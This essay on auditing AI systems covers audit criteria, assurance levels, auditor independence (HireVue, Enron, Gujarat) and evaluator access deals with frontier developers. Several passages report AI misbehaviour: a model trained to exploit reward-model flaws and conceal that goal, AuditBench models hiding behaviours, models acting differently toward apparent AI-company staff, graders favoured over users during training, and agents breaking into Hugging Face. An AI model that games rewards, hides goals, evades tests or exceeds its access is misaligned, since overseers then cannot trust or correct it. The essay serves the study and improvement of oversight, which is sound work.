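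Like any fixed standard, these criteria let customers compare two banks and give the auditor a clear basis for refusing a certificate. But most of the permitted evidence is documentary, and a company with good lawyers can document a mediocre system very well. The "should" criteria make this worse because one bank can test its model on applicants with unusual incomes, another can write a careful explanation of why it did not, and both pass. A "shall" criterion can have the same weakness. If it requires a bank to measure a gap in approval rates but sets no limit on the gap, the bank can pass by measuring a large gap without reducing it.

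ForHumanity lets the auditor's report also state whether compliance is merely sufficient or "mature", if the contract provides for it.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues instead grade how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate the depth of the audit, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could in principle be very confident that a developer's safeguards are poor.

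| Level | Typical duration | What it demands | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside tests of one system, selected internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; abilities that only expert testing brings out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeating some of the developer's own tests, removing safeguards to see what the model can do, interviews across departments, checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
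| AAL-3, high | Several years | Authority to examine any system or decision, automated monitoring, several auditors, payment from someone other than the auditee | Collusion among several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Independent teams, unannounced inspections, physical tests of computer chips, rewards for whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

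Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are very uncertain. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, with investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought the higher levels could follow in early and late 2027 if significant investment started soon. AAL-4 is meant to provide enough confidence to verify an agreement between rival countries, such as the United States and China.

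The levels help readers because "we found no problem" can mean different things. At AAL-1, the auditor might say that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm from direct evidence that the company followed its own release procedure. Neither statement would rule out the possibility that the company was lying.

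Even the deepest audit needs criteria. The scale is easy to misread, since a company could advertise an "AAL-2 audit" as if it had scored a two. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not accept an engagement at AAL-1, the lowest level, as an audit. They include it because it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

### Testing the developer's own claims

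Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting instead from the developer's specific claims about safety, which outside evaluators try to verify or disprove. The proposal concerns scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before continuing to build frontier AI:

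- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
- The developer would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

An auditor can work out from claims like these what to look for. One attempt at subversion in the internal logs would disprove the claim that there had been none. Confirming it is much harder, because the auditor needs complete logs and some reason to think that an attempt would show up in them. Clean logs are weak evidence if the developer would have missed the reasoning behind an attempt. An auditor who receives only the finished model cannot properly check the claim about training, because that requires training records.

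Claim-based review suits a fast-moving field. A developer can revise its claims for each new model without waiting for a standards body, and it knows its own system better than an outsider writing general rules. Specific claims are also easier to disprove than a promise to take safety seriously.

This approach misses problems that the developer's claims don't cover. The vendor of the loan model might claim that approval rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points. An auditor could confirm this and never discover that the model treats older applicants badly. Apollo partly avoids the problem by specifying which claims a developer must be able to make, so that the developer can't choose only the convenient ones. But its four claims cover only subversion. A developer could satisfy all of them and still let thieves copy the model, or let a customer use it to plan an attack.

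For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's claims and also judge its practices against outside standards, using measures the auditors can choose themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes another kind of outside work, in which specialists design an assessment that the developer lacks the expertise or resources to do alone. Such an assessment can uncover risks that the developer has made no claims about. But the developer must still notice where it needs help, unless the auditor has the right to widen the scope.

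For the loan model, a sensible contract would probably mix these forms. It would set yes-or-no requirements for the decision logs and the right to a human review, and treat the vendor's accuracy figures as claims to test. The report should state how much the auditor verified directly and how much came from the bank's own account.

### HireVue's narrow audit

HireVue sells software for video interviews, and more than 700 companies were using it by early 2021. Its algorithms scored candidates' recorded answers, and some also analysed candidates' facial movements. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, a HireVue executive said in 2019 that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a competency score. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

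HireVue had ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audit its software in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) clearly defines the target as HireVue's ready-made assessments for hiring people early in their careers, which scored candidates in eight areas such as adaptability and problem solving. In the use ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales.

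ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documents and asked HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail them. It did not examine the training data or the code, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), although HireVue said it had not limited ORCAA's access.

The audit led to at least one change. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to analyse, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers such as "I don't know" and began scoring those by algorithm. This closed the gap in human review rates, but it does not by itself prove that the new scores were fairer.

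ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also wrote that the audit was not comprehensive, that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that it had accepted HireVue's word about which fixes were complete.

In its press release of 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and described the audited product as "a representative use case", which is nearly the opposite of what ORCAA had written. The company also announced that it had removed visual analysis from new assessments, though older ones could keep it until their annual review.

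Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, argued that HireVue had used a partial quotation to suggest that all its assessments were free of bias. He wrote that the audit did not examine the criticized products, including those using facial analysis and predictions of job performance. ORCAA did record people's concerns about facial analysis and note that HireVue was phasing it out, but it reported no test of the feature. Carrier, of ForHumanity, went further in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), saying that reports like HireVue's were not audits but "a consulting gig".

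HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the audit. HireVue also told The Markup that it had published the report and specified the scenario in its press release. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that ORCAA had asked for a single use case, and that HireVue and ORCAA had chosen a representative one that overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through. That is hard to reconcile with ORCAA's own statement that it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case because difficult examples are more instructive. That is a good reason to choose a case, but it makes the case a poor basis for generalising.

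O'Neil declined to comment. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that any problem with how HireVue released the results was connected to the lack of legal standards for audits. Appel is partly right, but the contract could have helped even without a law. ORCAA had stated the scope accurately, and the misleading description came from HireVue. ForHumanity has auditees agree in advance to a disclaimer and to rules for using its certification marks. A similar clause could have required HireVue to repeat ORCAA's limits wherever it quoted the conclusion. This would have been especially useful because, as Engler found, readers had to promise not to share the report in order to download it.

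"Work as advertised" was also a weak criterion, since it depends on what the company chooses to advertise. HireVue later commissioned a broader audit with more definite measures. It said that outside auditors would test its algorithms, starting in January 2023, for bias by race, gender and the two combined, across several job levels and uses, but it did not list age.

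## Choosing an auditor and protecting its independence

A well-drawn scope is of little use if the auditor has a reason to go easy on the firm it audits. The White House accord calls for independent auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define independence, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The gap is real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules.

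Anyone choosing an auditor has to ask about specific conflicts of interest. An auditor barred from owning shares in the vendor of a hiring tool may still hope to sell that vendor consulting next year.

### Six conflicts of interest

| Conflict | Usual safeguard | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor helped to design or prepare what it now examines | No advice and audit for the same client | A list of the auditor's other work for the auditee in recent years, with fees |
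| The auditor depends on the auditee's fees | A limit on income from one client, or payment through a third party | The client's share of income, for the audit team's office as well as the whole firm |
| The auditor owns shares in the auditee | A ban covering the firm, the audit team and their close families | Signed declarations that also cover options and investment funds |
| The auditor's staff have friends or relatives at the auditee | Disclosure, and keeping people with close ties off the team | The names of the team, their past employers and a statement about ties |
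| The auditor hopes for more work, or its staff hope for jobs | Fixed terms, rotation and a waiting period before changing sides | The length of the contract, and where earlier auditors went next |
| The auditor needs the auditee's permission to speak | No veto over publication, and narrow grounds for redaction agreed in advance | A statement of who could change the report, with every redaction marked |

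Small AI auditors will find it hard to meet limits on the share of fees that comes from one client. The international ethics code for accountants requires an outside review when one listed company supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. A specialist with four equal clients gets 25% from each. Such a firm can still do honest work, but readers should know how much it would lose if a client left.

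An auditor's hope of future work from the firm is difficult to check because nothing has happened yet. A fixed-fee contract for several years helps, since the auditor keeps the second year's work even if the first year's report is unfavourable. But long contracts also give auditors time to become comfortable with the people they examine, which is why accountants rotate the partner in charge.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

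The rule against auditing one's own advice gets much of its present force from the collapse of Enron, an American energy company, and of its auditor Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. It began correcting its accounts in October 2001 and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Many employees lost their jobs and retirement savings.

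Andersen had approved Enron's accounts after advising the company on some of the arrangements behind them. In 2000, according to ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems*, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. These fees were about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, but its Houston office and the partner in charge of the account depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did.

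When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after the company complained. Andersen had the expertise to see the problem, but it let Enron influence who could raise it.

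Andersen staff later shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

In 2000, the US securities regulator had proposed banning much of this consulting. After strong opposition from accounting firms, it settled largely for making companies disclose what they paid for it. Investors could therefore look up Enron's consulting fees months before the company collapsed, but the disclosure did little to help them.

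The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a listed company's auditor from also selling it bookkeeping, financial system design, internal audit and several other services. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, hires and pays the auditor, and the lead partner must step aside after five years. The Act allows some other services, such as tax advice, if the committee approves them, so the rule is less strict than its common summary, "advise or audit, but not both". ForHumanity's rule for AI audits follows the stricter version.

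ForHumanity considers Enron an extreme outlier, in contrast to the "99.99%" of audits that are regular, rather than proof that audits fail when they matter most. It argues that the scandal taught people how to build a sounder system, and points out that analysts eventually caught Enron because the company had to publish accounts. ForHumanity accepts that determined fraudsters can always beat transparent rules, and would design audits for companies that intend to comply.

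The part about learning from failure is persuasive, and Sarbanes-Oxley is a good example. The 99.99% figure is much weaker evidence. It seems to count an audit as sound if no scandal followed, but an auditor who overlooks an ordinary problem usually causes no scandal. To find out how often that happens, someone has to measure again.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies environmental audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many polluting factories to have a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state regulator.

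The trial covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system that ran for two years from 2009. These factories no longer picked their own auditors but were assigned them at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then revisited a random fifth of the sites and repeated the readings, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

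The researchers also took their own measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly on the factories assigned to them than on the factories that had hired them. These firms had the same skills and equipment in both cases, so incompetence cannot explain the false reports.

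Factories under the new system also cut their emissions modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

Gujarat's factories had outside auditors all along, but their emissions fell only after the auditors stopped depending on the factories for work. Carrier argued on Pondering AI that people do things properly until they get busy or the boss moves a deadline, and that an outside auditor changes this. The Gujarat case suggests that the auditor also has to be independent of the firm.

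Much of the Gujarat design would suit audits of a hiring tool. If the vendor keeps complete decision logs, a second firm can recalculate how often the tool rejected older applicants, perhaps within days. A regulator could order this check for one audit in five, without telling the auditors which one.

Frontier models are harder to re-measure than smoke emissions, which have a unit, a legal limit and a standard instrument. When testers check whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, the result depends on the instructions, the software tools and the testers' patience. A second team would also need the same access as the first, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time that team arrives.

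Paying auditors a bonus when their findings match could do harm, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is trying to deceive its developer, and the bonus would reward each for guessing what the other will say. It would be safer to have a second team grade a sample of the saved test transcripts without seeing the first team's grades. An overseer could also plant a known flaw in a test version of the model and see whether the auditor finds it.

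Random assignment is also less effective in a small market. Six companies signed the White House accord, and few organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth. If there were only three qualified auditors, each could expect to audit the same companies repeatedly. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a factory, whereas in Illinois an unfavourable audit is not itself a violation. More honest reports might therefore change developers' behaviour less than they changed the factories'.

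### Who chooses and who pays

Most AI companies that want an audit choose and pay the auditor themselves, as Gujarat's factories did. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares types of auditor and describes those that the audited company selects as flexible and expert, but inclined to be lenient in the hope of being chosen again.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced an arrangement of this kind. Staff led by Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will work inside Anthropic, attack its models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work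 directly, although its own announcement said that pooled or government funding, neither of which existed yet, would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for saying so, but this does not change Accenture's incentives.

Accenture is unlikely to depend on the fees. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of revenue. But Enron's fees were a similarly small part of Andersen's income, and that did not protect Andersen's judgement. It would be more useful to know how much of Faculty's income, and of its managers' bonuses, comes from Anthropic.

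The larger conflict is that Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group around its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damning report on Claude by Accenture's evaluators could hurt their own colleagues' sales.

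In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's income from Claude is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that rule. The two companies could reduce the problem by publishing the amount and keeping the evaluators' pay separate from Claude sales, but Accenture as a whole would still have a stake in Claude's reputation.

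**Philanthropy.** METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents, relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. If a company stopped providing free access, METR would have to pay for access or do less work.

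METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an undated appeal for funds, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the organisation was open to donations from employees of AI developers. It excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by a frontier AI company's employees.

Personal ties are harder to remove. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people being examined, would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Evaluators who work inside a developer may also grow close to its staff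 over time.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. Bak-Coleman argues that many of them belong to one network, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Passing the money through a charity does not obviously remove the link between the investors and the evaluators, and Bak-Coleman asks whether people would accept the same arrangement for oil or tobacco.

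The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the direction of the bias is less clear here. A tobacco company that funds research wants it to find little harm. A donor who owns AI shares may want the same, but a donor who gives because of fears about AI may prefer alarming results. A reader has reason to discount the findings either way. METR's policy includes a sensible test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the work materially less if METR published the full details of a staff member's conflict and role in the assessment. However, METR applies that test to itself, and the test would carry more weight if an outsider applied it.

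Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This answers part of Gyges's complaint, made a month earlier, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. But a company can still decline to renew an arrangement with its auditor, unless a contract or law prevents it.

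*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes the design closest to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies into a pooled fund and assign an auditor to each job. An auditor could then report problems without losing its next contract.

The fees would be opt-in, though, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out, which Gujarat's factories could not do. Making the scheme compulsory could be difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to many of the securities they rate, because the sellers of those securities were choosing and paying the agencies. The final law required a study first, and the board was never created.

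**An insurer** has a good reason to want an accurate report, because it will have to pay if there is an accident. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes the results. An insurer that covers discrimination claims could likewise choose the auditor of a hiring tool and set the premium by what the auditor finds. But it would care mainly about losses it has insured. A rejected applicant who never sues costs it nothing, and a policy that pays out at most $50 million gives it little reason to investigate a possible billion-dollar disaster.

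Stein and colleagues looked at nine auditing systems in high-risk fields, including aircraft safety and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe, the claims were hard to verify and the information was sensitive. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need inside access to a model. Private auditors under public oversight could examine governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary outside access.

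A public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this. The study describes how existing systems divide the work but does not measure how well they perform, so it cannot prove that public auditors would do better. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed US federal agencies to more partisan influence, and partly for that reason it prefers private auditors under government supervision.

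A compulsory pooled fund with assigned auditors is the best-supported design, at least for audits that a second team can repeat. Until one exists, a company that pays its own auditor can copy parts of the design by letting its independent directors choose the auditor, fixing the fee for several years and paying a second firm to repeat a randomly selected part of the work.

### Independence against competence and speed

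Strict independence rules could leave almost nobody to examine frontier developers. Barnes explains that safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained its models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for those developers and compete with the developers' pay. These people often have friends and former colleagues in the industry, and excluding them all would remove many of the people best able to notice a misleading test.

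A large accounting firm may have fewer personal ties, but its staff may not recognise a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to judge a whole AI system.

One answer is to divide the work among different people. Stein and colleagues separate an audit into developing the methods, collecting the evidence and judging it. A former employee of the developer might help collect evidence, since they know where the records are and which questions staff would rather avoid. People without such ties would judge the evidence and sign the report. But these judges may need the former employee to explain what the evidence means. The judges should at least see any objection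 in writing, including one from an expert who has since left the team, as Bass did at Andersen.

Having to hire quickly makes it harder to choose an independent auditor. The accord's signatories agreed on deadlines on 3 December 2026 and then had four weeks to hire an external auditor. That favours firms that already work with them and therefore have ties to them. A developer could reasonably start with such a firm if the developer discloses the ties and limits the contract to a few months, which leaves time to find an unconnected longer-term auditor.

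The shortage is a much weaker excuse for conflicts of interest when auditing a hiring tool. Comparing rejection rates requires competent statistics and some knowledge of employment law, which many firms can supply. The buyer can ask who will do the work, what they have audited before and whether the firm has ever told a paying client that it had failed an audit. If the firm never has, it may just have had good clients, but the buyer should ask to see a past report and check how it presents the least flattering results.

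## Getting access to systems, records and staff

An independent auditor can reach a worthless conclusion if the firm it audits shows it very little. Illinois will give auditors of the largest frontier developers a legal right of access from 2028. Until then, each developer decides what access to give, and evaluators negotiate it in each contract.

### What each kind of access can establish

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. The easiest check is to send the model requests and read its answers, which is called black-box access. If the model gives serious help, the claim is false. If it refuses, the auditor learns less, because the model may be refusing something it is able to do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to improve on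 this. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers any request. It can also reveal the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

An auditor can see a long run of refusals and still miss a rare failure. If the model wrongly complies once in every 2,000 attempts, an auditor who tries 1,000 times has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures. A million attempts by the public would produce about 500.

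Grey-box access lets an auditor see part of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next fragment of text. The auditor can tell from these probabilities that the model came close to helping with a request, even if it never did.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect everything inside a model and retrain it, which helps test a developer's claim that the model can't carry out attacks. If a model that always refuses can carry out attacks competently after a little retraining, it almost certainly had the skill already. If it still can't after extensive retraining, the developer's claim becomes more credible, though another team might retrain the model better.

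Auditors can learn from documents and logs what happened before they arrived, such as which tests the developer ran, which results it left out and how the model behaved when staff used it. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique of it by one of Anthropic's own teams. An internal critique can show an outsider where the company's specialists had doubts. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

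Interviews help an auditor find the right documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. But employees can be mistaken or loyal to their employer, so an auditor should check what they say against the records where possible.

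To audit a hiring tool, it may be enough to have the decision logs and someone at the employer who can explain why the settings were changed, without access to the model's internals.

Time also limits what auditors can examine. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Their scale extends to evaluations lasting more than 20 working days, which is long enough to design new tests and repeat the ones that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues would accept black-box access and minimal information for a minor update to a model, but would consider white-box access and comprehensive information for a sudden jump in ability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

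Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. An evaluator could work out a model's size and design from its probabilities, or use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably handle these risks. Evaluators might read documents in a secure room, use accounts that expire, and analyse the model through software that prevents copying.

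### How far queries can go

In 2024, outside evaluators of frontier models usually had only black-box access, meaning they could send requests to a model and read its responses but not inspect its internals. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that year, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that this was not enough for a serious audit, because auditors have to guess which requests will make the model fail. Access to the internals would let them calculate how to change a request to make failure more likely, or retrain the model to bring out a hidden skill. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results.

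Anthropic researchers tested this question a year later. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the secret goal of getting high scores from the software that rates its answers during training, even where that software was wrong. They made up a list of flaws in the software, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained the model on invented documents describing them. The model learned to exploit the flaws, and further training taught it not to reveal its goal.

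Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its training data and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth team could only send queries to the model and did not discover the goal.

This fits the 2024 argument, but there were only four teams, and the successful ones had both the weights and the data, so it is unclear which mattered more. The data also included the invented documents, which described the model's fault more plainly than real training data usually will.

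The 2025 experiment has a larger successor, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 behaviours that it does not admit to, such as a secret political loyalty. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that use other models to write many varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals helped only sometimes. Models trained on invented documents, like the one in the 2025 experiment, were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

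The agent's results may not apply to skilled human teams, who might make better use of the internals. But an auditor with a small budget may gain more from good automated querying than from weights that nobody on the team can interpret.

More queries will not help if the model recognises the person asking. In an August 2026 study reported by Krywko, the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their chain of thought that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this catches problems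 only after they have happened, which is a good reason to test beforehand as well.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

Until recently, OpenAI's evaluators needed its written approval before publishing, according to sample contract terms in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The terms themselves were also confidential, so an evaluator with too little access might have been unable to tell anyone.

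In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

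OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms for Apollo, and Transluce describes its own terms in some detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
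|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What is open | Internal tools, with "employee-like" access | In the first stage, selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records and relevant researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests; transcripts; safety documents |
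| Who publishes | METR | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing about internal-only models |
| What the developer may redact | Security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may reveal about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on the missing material | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

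METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for misbehaviour during that run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and by the definition of an audit it is closer to consulting.

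OpenAI's terms give assessors much less access than an employee would have, and Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

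One of Transluce's terms with OpenAI is worth copying. Transluce can request more access and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model come too late, and its earlier work with OpenAI offers some support for this. Apollo reports that during reinforcement learning, models could increasingly favour what their graders preferred over what users had asked for. Tests of the final model alone could not show when that tendency began or what had rewarded it.

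A company's internal use of its AI systems is another reason to give evaluators access to its logs. In an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, and two co-authors write that a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 (Koch, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. According to the article, OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. An evaluator might have learned of these incidents earlier by reading OpenAI's internal logs, if the contract covered them.

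Anthropic adds that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and give the public their evidence and conclusions instead. The public would then have to trust the evaluators a great deal.

Close contact with staff could make an evaluator less trustworthy. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday nights, and then have to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

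Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people more than documents, so keeping auditors away from the staff is no solution. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A developer and its evaluator could also rotate the people on site, though each new team would have to learn where everything is.

OpenAI's list of approved employees is a poor way to keep evaluators from becoming too close to its staff. Evaluators can still become friendly with the people on the list, and may never meet employees who disagree with those people.

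### Redaction in practice

Amodei said that Anthropic could remove sensitive information from a report but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and OpenAI accepted the same limit in its agreement with Apollo. But Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety." Edwards expected commercial and political motives to determine what was published.

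METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, soon tested these terms. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

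Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers know that they are taking much of the argument on trust, but they still cannot check it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert could have read it differently.

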